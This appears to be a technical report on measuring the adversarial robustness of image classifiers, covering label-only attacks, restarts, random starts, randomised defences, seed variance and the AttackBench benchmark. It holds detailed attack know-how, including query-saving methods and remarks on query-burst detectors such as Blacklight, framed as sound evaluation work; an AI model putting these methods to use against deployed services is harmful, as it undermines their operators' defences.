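The current image lies on a sphere centered on the original image, on the wrong side of the decision boundary. All images on this sphere are equally far from the original. A sideways step moves the current image along the sphere to a place where the boundary may be closer to the original, and an inward step moves it to a smaller sphere.

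In the earlier example of a two-pixel linear classifier, the original image is at (0.9, 0.8) and the minimum distance is 0.5. Suppose the attack has reached (0.18, 0.59), at a distance of 0.75, where the score is −0.5 and the label is wrong. A sideways step to (0.15, 0.8) would give a score of 0.25 and a correct label, so the attack rejects it. A step the other way, to (0.3, 0.35), gives a score of −1.1. Moving a fifth of the way from there towards the original reaches (0.42, 0.44), where the score is −0.38. The label is still wrong, and the distance has fallen to 0.6.

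The attack sets both step sizes from its success rates. Over short enough steps the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of random sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. The attack shortens the sideways step if far fewer do, and lengthens it if half or more do. It adjusts the inward step in the same way. Close to the nearest boundary point there is almost no room to move inwards, so the inward step shrinks towards zero and the search ends.

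Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with gradient attacks on ordinary networks, using 1,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 for ImageNet. They reported the median squared change per pixel value. The table shows these results as L2 norms, calculated using the networks' usual input sizes.

| Model | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.84 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
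| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Using only labels, the boundary attack came within 28% of the better gradient attack's distance on every model, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly better than both. Neither gradient attack was run at full strength, since Carlini and Wagner's used default settings and DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. The distances also can't be compared with those in other papers. For example, Rony and colleagues measured a median of 0.40 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on Inception-v3, nearly three times the figure here.

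The boundary attack needs many queries to reach this precision. If it starts at a distance of 50 and each accepted move reduces that distance by 0.1%, it needs about 4,600 accepted moves to reach 0.5, and every rejected move also uses queries.

### HopSkipJump: estimating the boundary's direction

A rejected step also carries information, because it shows that a particular point lies on the correct side of the boundary. The boundary attack throws this away. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses it to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round has three parts after an initial binary search between the original and a misclassified image has found a point $x_t$ close to the boundary:

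1. Add many tiny random perturbations to $x_t$ and record the label each time. Average the perturbations, counting those that gave a wrong label as positive and those that gave the right label as negative.
2. Step from $x_t$ in the direction of this average, shortening the step until it ends at a wrong label.
3. Search along the line from the new image to the original for the next boundary point.

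The average in the first part is

$$\hat n=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+s\,u_b)\,u_b,$$

where the $u_b$ are B random directions of length 1, s is a small probe length, and φ is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one. It approximates the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

In the two-pixel example, the boundary point (0.3, 0.625) is 0.625 from the original. The normal towards the wrong side is (−0.6, −0.8), so a step of 0.25 along it leads to (0.15, 0.425). That image is further from the original, but the line from it back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.4, 0.55), which is 0.559 from the original.

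Chen and colleagues proved that, if the normals are exact, the rounds converge to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but more distant points on a curved boundary can have it too, so the distance found may still be larger than the minimum.

The estimated normals are also rough. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, worked out the accuracy of a very similar estimate from q random directions in d dimensions. Its cosine with the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle, averages about

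$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}.$$

When an attack sees only labels and estimates the gradient from queries along 200 directions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.20 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.03 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Reaching 0.5 on the larger image would take about 59,000 queries, while one backward pass through the classifier gives the exact gradient.

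*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that HopSkipJump achieves smaller median perturbations than the boundary attack. *SurFree* (Maho, 2021) says that research on removing watermarks from images had all the method's ingredients from 1997 onwards, and that one attack from that field is very similar.

Chen and colleagues wanted to use fewer queries partly because online services limit them. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, and a provider can treat a burst of nearly identical pictures as fraud. Blacklight, a defence that looks for such bursts, detected every HopSkipJump attack after about nine queries in tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. A detector like this can stop an outsider but doesn't change the minimum distance, so an evaluator who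 wants to measure that distance should switch it off.

### Ray search

Ray-search attacks look for the best direction in which to leave the original image. For a direction θ, the attack defines g(θ) as the distance at which the label first becomes wrong:

$$g(\theta)=\min\left\{\lambda>0:\ x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\ \text{has a wrong label}\right\}.$$

The smallest value of g over all directions is the minimum distance. The attack can therefore minimise g, which usually changes smoothly with direction, instead of searching directly on yes-or-no answers. For the linear classifier, g is the minimum distance divided by the cosine of the angle between θ and the best direction. Along (−0.96, −0.28) that cosine is 0.8, so g is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

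Measuring g takes a binary search with several queries, and the first attack of this kind, OPT, ran one for every direction it compared. Its successor, Sign-OPT, only checks whether a new direction is better, which takes one query. It moves along the new direction by the current distance and checks the label. In the example, moving 0.625 along (−0.8, −0.6) leads to (0.4, 0.425), where the score is −0.5. The label is already wrong there, so the boundary must be less than 0.625 away in that direction. Sign-OPT repeats this test for many small random turns, combines the results into an estimate of the slope of g, and turns θ in the direction that reduces g.

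Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum. Their attack, ARS-OPT, uses its earlier moves to predict a point ahead of the current direction and estimates the slope there. They proved that an idealised version closes the gap to the best distance at a rate of 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), which should not be expected for a deep network.

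### Guidance from other models

An attacker without the target's gradients may have a surrogate, another model trained on similar data, and can use its gradients to choose directions to try. Prior-OPT, an attack by Ma and colleagues, finds where the current ray crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, then computes the gradient of the surrogate's logit difference there. This gives the change of direction that would shorten the ray fastest on the surrogate.

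Prior-OPT uses a binary search to measure the target's slope along the surrogate's direction, and does the same for one direction combined from random probes. It then weights the two directions by their measured slopes, so a surrogate direction that works poorly on the target gets little weight.

Even a poor match can help. If the surrogate's direction has a cosine α with the true one, the average squared cosine of the combined estimate is approximately

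$$\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\frac{2q}{\pi d}.$$

On a 224 by 224 image with 200 directions, a surrogate with α = 0.1 raises the typical cosine from 0.03 to about 0.10.

Ma and colleagues tested up to five surrogate models on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean L2 distances after 10,000 queries to the target model. The first row is Sign-OPT, and the others are Prior-OPT.

| Surrogates | ResNet-101 | Swin Transformer | GC ViT |
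|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 9.90 | 7.19 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 9.63 | 5.95 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 4.90 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.58 | 2.16 |

The first surrogate was always ResNet-50. Using it more than halved the distance on ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family, but barely helped on Swin, a transformer, which processes images differently. Adding ConViT, a hybrid closer to a transformer, halved the distance on Swin. The attack's result therefore depends partly on which surrogates the attacker has, so an evaluator should name them. The query counts also exclude computation on the surrogates.

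### Distance against query budget

Xu and colleagues compared their attacks with 13 others on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean L2 distances for some untargeted attacks on two undefended networks. PARS-OPT is ARS-OPT with surrogates, and QEBA is a 2020 refinement of HopSkipJump.

| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
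|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA | fewer dimensions | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT-S | fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT | two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

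PARS-OPT's distances were 22% to 30% of HopSkipJump's. Momentum contributed little to that gain on Inception-v4, where plain ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT at 10,000 queries, but it helped on Swin.

Searching in fewer dimensions made a larger difference. ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions, whereas Inception-v4's input has 268,203. By the formula above, the estimate from 200 random directions then has a cosine of about 0.12 instead of 0.02, though only with the part of the true direction that lies inside the smaller space. QEBA, published five years earlier, also searches a smaller space. It beat ARS-OPT-S on Inception-v4 at every budget, but ARS-OPT-S was well ahead on Swin.

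Surrogates helped much less in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, the mean distance was 7.38 for ARS-OPT-S, 12.32 for PARS-OPT with two surrogates, and 19.52 for HopSkipJump.

These papers measure success rates under generous limits. Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They report that after 10,000 queries, PARS-OPT succeeded on 78.8% of images and Sign-OPT on 19.4%. They count any perturbation below √(0.001d) as a success, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 by 224 image, that limit is 12.3, four times the customary ImageNet limit.

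Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed DPAttack to use far fewer queries. It changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches only over which values go up and which go down. It takes its first pattern of signs from the image's frequency statistics, which requires no queries, then flips groups of signs and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. The table gives success rates in percent at an L2 limit of 5, on 200 ImageNet images. The Tangent attack is a variant of HopSkipJump, and SurFree tries random directions without estimating the boundary's normal.

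| Attack | ResNet-50, 100 queries | ResNet-50, 1,000 | ResNet-50, 5,000 | ViT-B/32, 100 queries | ViT-B/32, 1,000 | ViT-B/32, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 5.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 29.5 |
| SurFree | 8.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 47.0 |
| Tangent | 8.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 6.5 | 22.0 | 55.5 |
| DPAttack | 18.0 | 44.5 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 |

DPAttack was clearly better up to 1,000 queries. At 5,000, its lead over Tangent was 2 points on ResNet-50 and 6.5 on ViT-B/32. With 200 images, each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

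The margin over HopSkipJump looks too large. HopSkipJump and Tangent reached almost the same distances on both networks in Xu and colleagues' tests, but Tangent succeeded six times as often as HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 in Liu and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues had retuned the number of probes per round for both attacks, because the default of 100 exceeds the whole budget when that budget is under 100 queries. A setting suited to such small budgets may have weakened HopSkipJump at 5,000 queries.

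DPAttack is also a poor choice for measuring minimum distances because it changes every value by the same amount, which the best L2 perturbation rarely does. Liu and colleagues found that gradient entries follow a nearly Gaussian distribution. On a linear model with Gaussian weights, even the perfect pattern of signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the best direction, so the distance it gives is about 25% larger than the minimum.

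### Comparing the results with gradient attacks

In Xu and colleagues' untargeted tests on Inception-v4, the smallest mean distance at 10,000 queries was 3.05. Rony and colleagues' gradient attack DDN reached a mean of 0.36 with 1,000 iterations on Inception-v3, an earlier network of the same family. The differences between the networks and images are too small to explain this eightfold gap. Most of it comes from the limited query budget, since the boundary attack came close to gradient attacks on the same models when run to convergence.

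If a label-only attack fails, that is therefore only weak evidence of robustness. An evaluator who used only PARS-OPT might conclude that an undefended network withstands many perturbations at the customary L2 limit of 3.0, even though much smaller ones can fool it.

Success by one of these attacks is far more informative than failure, because it can show that a gradient attack missed adversarial examples within the size limit. Suppose a model has 80% robust accuracy under PGD at some limit, and a boundary attack then finds adversarial examples within that limit for 30% of the images still classified correctly. Robust accuracy is then at most 56%, so the PGD figure is too high, however many steps PGD took.

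Defences are often suspected of gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker but leaves adversarial examples in place. Defensive distillation is an example. The Bethge Lab, which developed the boundary attack, reports that the attack worked on a distilled network, as expected, because it never uses gradients. Brunner tested a range of later defences with a boundary attack guided by surrogate models and found that many did not increase robustness, though a few did.

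An attack that doesn't use gradients can narrowly beat one that does because the gradient attack was poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack beat Carlini and Wagner's attack (0.13 against 0.15), but the network had no defence, and DeepFool also reached 0.13 using gradients. Poor settings are a more likely explanation there than gradient masking, so the next step is to try other losses and step sizes before attributing the result to the model.

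Evaluators should compare the attacks image by image, because failures on individual images may not show up in an average. If a gradient attack finds the smaller perturbation on 90 of 100 images and a label-only attack finds it on the other 10, the gradient attack will probably have the smaller mean, but it has still overestimated the distance on those 10. The evaluator should use the smaller distance for each image.

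## Random starts, restarts and seeds

Many attacks make random choices, so a second run on the same model can find perturbations that the first one missed. Other sources of randomness are the image from which a boundary attack starts, any noise the model adds to its own calculations, and the seed used to train the model. An evaluator has to treat these sources differently, because rerunning an attack improves the estimate for the same model, while retraining produces a new one.

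### Random starting points

PGD often starts at a random point in the ball of allowed perturbations. A uniform draw from an L2 ball is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,U^{1/d}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

where g holds d independent draws from a standard normal distribution and U is a single draw between 0 and 1. Dividing g by its norm gives a direction, and all directions are equally likely because the normal density depends only on the distance from the centre. The d-th root is there because a ball of radius r has a volume proportional to $r^d$, so in high dimensions almost all of the volume lies near the surface. In two dimensions, half of the draws have a norm above 0.71ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, half have a norm above 0.9998ε, and only about 4 in 100 trillion fall below 0.99ε.

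Code written for L-infinity attacks usually draws each value of the starting perturbation between −ε and ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5, that gives an L2 norm of about 16, or 32 times the limit, so the code has to rescale the perturbation for an L2 attack.

A start drawn uniformly from the L2 ball lies nearly ε from the original image but hardly changes the model's output. A random direction has only about 1/√d of its length along the gradient, where d is the number of input dimensions, so a start at a distance of 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.009 along the gradient. Two such starts are about 1.4ε apart, but PGD may well reach the same point from both.

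In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) choose starts that change the logits instead. They give each class a random weight between −1 and 1, then take two steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits while staying within the limit. With weights of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, the steps tend to raise the first and third logits and lower the second. The ordinary attack begins from there, and each restart draws new weights. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the logits of two such starts were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for uniform starts. Starts made with two ordinary PGD steps were only 0.43 apart, presumably because those steps change the logits in the same way every time.

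Tashiro and colleagues also tried these starts with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which originally had no random restarts, and kept the smallest of ten perturbations for each image. Using these starts instead of Gaussian ones reduced the mean distance from 1.58 to 1.32 on an ImageNet model, from 0.71 to 0.67 on a CIFAR-10 model, and only from 2.27 to 2.25 on MNIST. They suspect that more strongly non-linear networks benefit more because varied inputs are less likely to produce varied outputs there.

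### What restarts add

If one run fools the model on an image with probability p, then k independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. At least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With p = 0.2, five runs succeed 67% of the time and ten succeed 89% of the time.

The formula applies to one image at a time, and p varies a lot between images. Using the average p for a whole test set overstates how much restarts help. In both columns below, a single run succeeds on 20% of the images.

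| Runs | Success if p = 0.2 for every image | Success if p = 1 for 10% of images, 0.5 for 20% and 0 for 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 29% |
| 10 | 89% | 30% |

In the last column the gain stalls at 30%, because every start fails on the other images. Those images may have no adversarial example within the limit, or every start may lead the attack to the same local maximum of the loss. More runs of the same attack can't distinguish these two cases. Once the gain stalls, changing the loss, the target class or the attack is a better use of the time. On Matyasko and Chau's MNIST models, for instance, PDGD with ten restarts beat L2 PGD with 100.

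A flat curve doesn't prove that restarts have stopped helping. If a single run has probability p = 0.001 of succeeding on an image, 100 runs have only a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while 10,000 runs almost certainly will. As a rule of thumb, when n independent runs have all failed on an image, the upper end of a 95% interval for p is about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 failures.

Agreement between attack seeds is also weak evidence that a robust accuracy estimate is correct. Tashiro and colleagues ran each of their tests three times. Under an L-infinity limit, PGD with 20 uniform starts gave a robust accuracy of 46.06% for a CIFAR-10 model, varying by only 0.02 points between trials. Output-diversified starts with the same amount of computation gave 44.45%, so the first estimate was at least 1.6 points too high.

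### Logit pairing

The best-known case of restarts breaking a defence involves logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that pairing images with their adversarial versions raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. The paper also proposed two variants that take less computation because they need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing uses pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

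*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) retested these methods. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images under an L-infinity limit of 0.3. The default attack used 40 steps of size 0.01, and the tuned attack used 200 steps of size about 0.2.

| Training method | Default settings, 1 run | Tuned settings, 1 run | Tuned settings, 10,000 runs |
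|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Better step settings and extra restarts each accounted for roughly half of the drop in accuracy of the two low-compute defences. After one tuned PGD run, the clean-pairing model still classified 291 images correctly, but PGD found adversarial examples for 250 of them from other starting points. Restarts also reversed the order of the last two models. After one run, adding logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy under attack by 1.1 points, but after 10,000 runs it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

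Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.3 guarantees a wrong label, because the true class then has a probability below 10% and some other class must have more. On some images, only runs with a good starting point exceeded 2.3. They had found many local maxima in the loss around the images, which explains why most runs ended below that value.

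A hundred runs were enough for a similar result on larger images. A model that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, kept 31.8% accuracy under default PGD. One tuned run cut this to 10.0%, and 100 runs cut it to 3.6%.

All of these are L-infinity results. The six L2-trained models in Croce and Hein's tests were much less sensitive to PGD's settings, so thousands of restarts would probably gain little on models like those. Even under L-infinity, 10,000 runs lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by less than 5 points. An evaluator could run five or ten restarts on all images, then try a few hundred on a small sample of the images still classified correctly. If many of those are then misclassified, the attack needs changing.

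### Starting images for boundary attacks

A boundary attack needs a starting image that the model already mislabels. Liu and colleagues observe that most label-only attacks start from random noise, a random image or a perturbation that changes every value equally, and that attack designers have largely neglected the choice of starting point.

An untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts, can usually start from noise. A targeted attack normally starts from an image of the target class. According to *Copy and Paste* (2019), a targeted attack that starts from the original image may need many queries to find the target class, while one that starts from an image of that class has the right label but begins far from the original.

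Brunner measured how the starting image affects targeted L2 attacks against an ImageNet network. The usual start was the closest image of the target class in the ImageNet validation set. The alternative was made by cutting out the most distinctive part of a target-class image, such as a terrier's head, and pasting it into the original. Brunner screened many sizes and positions on a surrogate model, so finding a start took fewer than ten queries to the target model. The pasted starts reduced the median number of queries from roughly 25,000 to 6,574 for the plain boundary attack, and from 3,906 to 1,093 for an attack that also used surrogate gradients and other aids.

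In one example, the attack had to make the network label a tow truck as a terrier. The usual start was at a distance of 207 and the pasted one at 13.8. After 15,000 queries, the distances were 10.4 and 3.25. But the benefit shrinks as the budget grows. With all the aids switched on, the two kinds of start succeeded on 94% and 95% of images by 15,000 queries. Brunner also counted any distance below 25.89 as a success, a threshold more than eight times the customary ImageNet limit. Some pasted images met it before the attack had begun, and a classifier is hardly making a mistake if it reports a terrier when there is a small picture of one in the corner. Pasting is therefore a good way to start a search, but a pasted image is of little use for measuring robustness until the search has reduced the distance.

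*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) also concentrates on the early queries. Its attack uses the edges in the images to bring the starting image closer to the original, first in large regions and then patch by patch, while keeping the target label. It doesn't estimate the boundary's direction, since estimating it is of little use when the boundary is far away. A method such as HopSkipJump can then continue the attack.

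An attack can also start from an adversarial example made on a substitute model. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) did this with score-based attacks under L-infinity limits. They use the word "seed" for the image under attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average number of queries per targeted adversarial example fell from 1,203 to 276. Part of this reduction came from the 64% of transferred examples that fooled the target immediately. For the rest, starting from the transferred image instead of the original still cut the average from 2,143 queries to 781.

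Against an adversarially trained network, the transferred start reduced queries by only about 4%, from 2,632 to 2,532. Using adversarially trained substitutes raised the saving to about 20%. A transferred start is therefore much help only when the substitute resembles the target, so evaluators need robust substitutes for the robust models they most want to test.

Suya and colleagues did not test boundary attacks. These attacks can't start directly from a failed transfer, because the model still labels it correctly. The evaluator can extend the perturbation in the same direction until the label changes, or start from another image. Only 10% of the examples from ordinary substitutes transferred to the adversarially trained network, so the evaluator would often have to do one of these.

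The starting image can also affect the result of a boundary attack, since the attack may stop at a boundary point that is only locally closest to the test image. Running the attack from several starting images and keeping the smallest distance for each test image reduces this error.

### Models that are themselves random

Some defences add noise to the image or choose parts of the network at random. The gradient from a single pass then reflects one random draw, and a step that raises the loss for that draw may lower it for the next. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over m draws at the same image:

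$$\bar g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L_i(x+\delta),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss under the i-th draw. Averaging keeps the part of the gradient that all draws share and shrinks the random part by a factor of √m. Suppose the shared part has length 1 and the random part has length 5, at right angles to it. One gradient then has a cosine of 0.20 with the shared direction, while an average over 20 draws has a cosine of 0.67. It also costs 20 times as much.

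Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on randomised CIFAR-10 defences under L-infinity limits, averaging over 20 draws per step. They changed Square Attack to accept a step only if it helped on average over 20 passes. They left out FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-distance attack, because it stops so close to the boundary that a slight variation in the model can undo the result. In all nine tests, robust accuracy was lower than the defence's own paper had reported, by more than 10 points in seven. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points over five runs. It is unclear how much of the drop came from averaging, because AutoAttack also lowered the scores of most deterministic models.

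Counting an attack as successful if the model gives a wrong label at any step is right for a deterministic model. For a random model, it can make the measured robust accuracy far too low, because it also counts errors that happen by chance. If the model mislabels an unaltered photograph on 2% of passes, 100 passes will produce at least one wrong label 87% of the time, even without an attack.

When the classifier itself is random, the evaluator should choose the final perturbation first and then classify the perturbed image on fresh random draws, say 100. The average share of correct labels is the robust accuracy. Classifying the unaltered images the same way shows how many errors come from the model's own noise. Croce and Hein used a similar method, taking for each image the attack that did best on average over five runs. However, they used the same five runs to choose the attack and to score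 it, so their accuracy figures may be slightly too low.

If a model's predictions are random, minimum distance needs a new definition, such as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model mislabel the image on at least half of its random draws. An attacker who can submit the same image many times may need only one error. That is a different test, and the report should state how many tries the attacker is allowed.

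Resetting the model's seed before every pass makes the output repeatable, but it also fits the attack to one random draw, and the attack may fail on others. The evaluator should leave the model's randomness on during the attack and set the seed only once, at the start of the experiment.

A defence's output for the same image can vary even without random numbers. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that detects adversarial examples by comparing batches of images statistically, then sends the suspicious ones through a denoiser. How it treats one image may therefore depend on the others in the batch, so anyone testing such a defence should report how they formed the batches.

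### Training seeds

A training seed sets a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small ResNets on MNIST that differed only in this seed. For each network and each of 100 test images, a verification program tried to prove that no L-infinity perturbation up to 0.007 could change the label. It succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of about 29 points across networks and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst. The standard deviation of their clean accuracies was only 0.057 points.

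Most of that spread comes from testing at a limit where the robustness curve is very steep. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A standard deviation of 29 points therefore corresponds to a sideways shift in a network's curve of about 0.001, or 14% of the limit. The networks do differ, but much less than it seems from the 29 points alone.

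The result also doesn't carry over directly to L2 attacks on robust models. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and their limit was less than a fortieth of the 0.3 that Mosbach and colleagues used on MNIST. They stopped training when test accuracy reached 99.4%, so some networks may have trained for longer than others. The verifier was limited to five minutes per image and may have failed to find proofs for some images that have no adversarial example. Part of the spread could therefore come from some networks being easier to verify.

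They compare their standard deviations with the gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2 to 10 points and were reported without confidence intervals. The comparison shows that a single training run per method is too little to rule out chance, though it doesn't show that the gains were due to chance, because those papers used different networks and limits.

Choosing the best of ten seeds would have worked on MNIST, where a network's scores on the first and second 50 images had a correlation of at least 0.97. On a set of Mars photographs, where the networks had to detect frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. That low figure may partly reflect the small sample, because with 50 images in each half, sampling error alone can reach 7 points, about as large as most of the differences between those networks. Anyone who selects a seed should do so on one set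 of images and report its score on another.

### What to fix, vary and report

| Source of randomness | Keep fixed | Vary | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack's starting point | Model, images and limit | Starting point, and the target class or loss if starts fail together | Number of runs, type of start, and worst result for each image |
| Starting image | Pool of candidate images and query budget | Several starting images per test image | Smallest distance, and all queries, including those used to find a start |
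| Model's own noise | The final perturbation, before scoring | The model's random draws | Mean accuracy on fresh draws, its standard deviation, and draws per gradient |
| Training seed | Training method, test images and attack | Seed, with a new network for each | Number of networks, mean and standard deviation |

The evaluator takes the worst case over attack runs for each image, because an adversarial example from any run is enough to show that the model is not robust on that image. Suppose two runs each leave 60 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 52 images remain correctly classified after both. Robust accuracy is then at most 52%, so the average of 60% is too high.

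Networks trained with different seeds each have their own robust accuracy, so the lowest result across seeds doesn't approach a single true value. If three networks have worst-case figures of 66%, 68% and 70%, the training method averages 68% with a standard deviation of 2 points. All three networks might resist the attack on only 58% of the images, but that figure isn't the robust accuracy of any of them. For someone who plans to use one particular network, the relevant figure is that network's own worst-case result.

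## Comparing and combining attacks at a fixed cost

An evaluator can use a fixed budget of queries to run one attack many times or to run several different attacks. Running several means choosing which ones to run and for how long. Published results are a poor guide to this choice, because nearly every paper that introduces an attack reports that the new attack beats earlier ones.

### Why published comparisons mislead

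Cinà and colleagues give three reasons why these claims can't all be accepted as stated. Papers test attacks on different models with different measures, use different implementations of the same attack, and allow different amounts of computation. For instance, two papers report median distances for Carlini and Wagner's attack on Inception-v3 that differ almost threefold.

The choice of measure alone can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attack A finds distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2 and 2 on five images, while attack B finds 0.4 on all of them. A has the smaller median, 0.3 against 0.4, but at a limit of 0.5 it leaves 40% of the images correctly classified, while B leaves none.

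Papers also scale the L2 norm differently. In their ImageNet tests, Dong and colleagues divided it by the square root of the number of pixel values and set a limit of √0.001, or about 0.03. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that equals 12.3 without the division, about four times the customary limit of 3.0.

Giving attacks the same number of iterations doesn't equalize their computation either. A thousand iterations of DDN take 2,000 queries, because each iteration uses one forward and one backward pass. Carlini and Wagner's attack can take 18,000 queries when it runs 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c.

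Dong and colleagues avoided some of these problems in 2019 by running 15 attacks on 16 models. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation limit and against the number of iterations or queries. Their plots show how quickly each attack lowers accuracy, but readers have to compare the curves by eye.

### AttackBench and its score

AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, tests every attack on the same models and images, with at most 2,000 queries per image. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, though its breakdown by data set adds up to 650. For L2, the benchmark ran 42 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and nine of the better ones on four ImageNet models.

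A wrapper around the model counts forward and backward passes. Once an image has used its 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also keeps the smallest adversarial perturbation from the whole run, because some programs return only the last one. Nearly all attacks ran with their default settings, so a low score may reflect poor defaults.

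To score the attacks on a model, AttackBench first takes the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. These distances give the best-known robustness curve, which falls to zero at some limit ε₀. Write ρ₀ for clean accuracy and A for the area under a curve between 0 and ε₀. The optimality score of an attack is

$$\frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}.$$

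An attack that finds no adversarial examples has a flat curve with area ρ₀ε₀, so it scores 0%. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%.

The five images from the start of this report have minimum distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, and the weaker attack found 0.6 instead of 0.4 for the third. ρ₀ε₀ is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and the areas are 0.52 for the weaker attack and 0.48 for the best curve. The weaker attack therefore scores (0.88 − 0.52)/(0.88 − 0.48) = 0.36/0.40, or 90%. If it had found nothing for the third image, it would score 65%.

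One very robust image can make the score less sensitive to errors on the others. If the last distance were 5 instead of 1.1, the same mistake on the third image would lower the score by only 1.5 points, to 98.5%. A complete failure on that image would still lower it to 66%. High scores are therefore good evidence that an attack rarely fails outright, but weaker evidence that its distances are close to the best known.

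### The L2 results

The table lists the five best and five worst L2 entries on CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over the five models. BIM is essentially PGD without a random start.

| Attack | Code | Score | Images fooled | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | AdvLib | 92.9 | 100% | 1,996 |
| APGD | original | 92.9 | 100% | 1,530 |
| APGD, targeted | original | 92.2 | 100% | 1,004 |
| PDGD | AdvLib | 91.7 | 99% | 1,988 |
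| FMN | AdvLib | 90.8 | 99.5% | 1,996 |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 40.6 | 98.6% | 511 |
| Single gradient step | several | 37.9 | 97.6% | 61 |
| DeepFool | ART | 32.3 | 84.9% | 1,610 |
| Brendel and colleagues' gradient attack | Foolbox | 30.9 | 38.3% | 660 |
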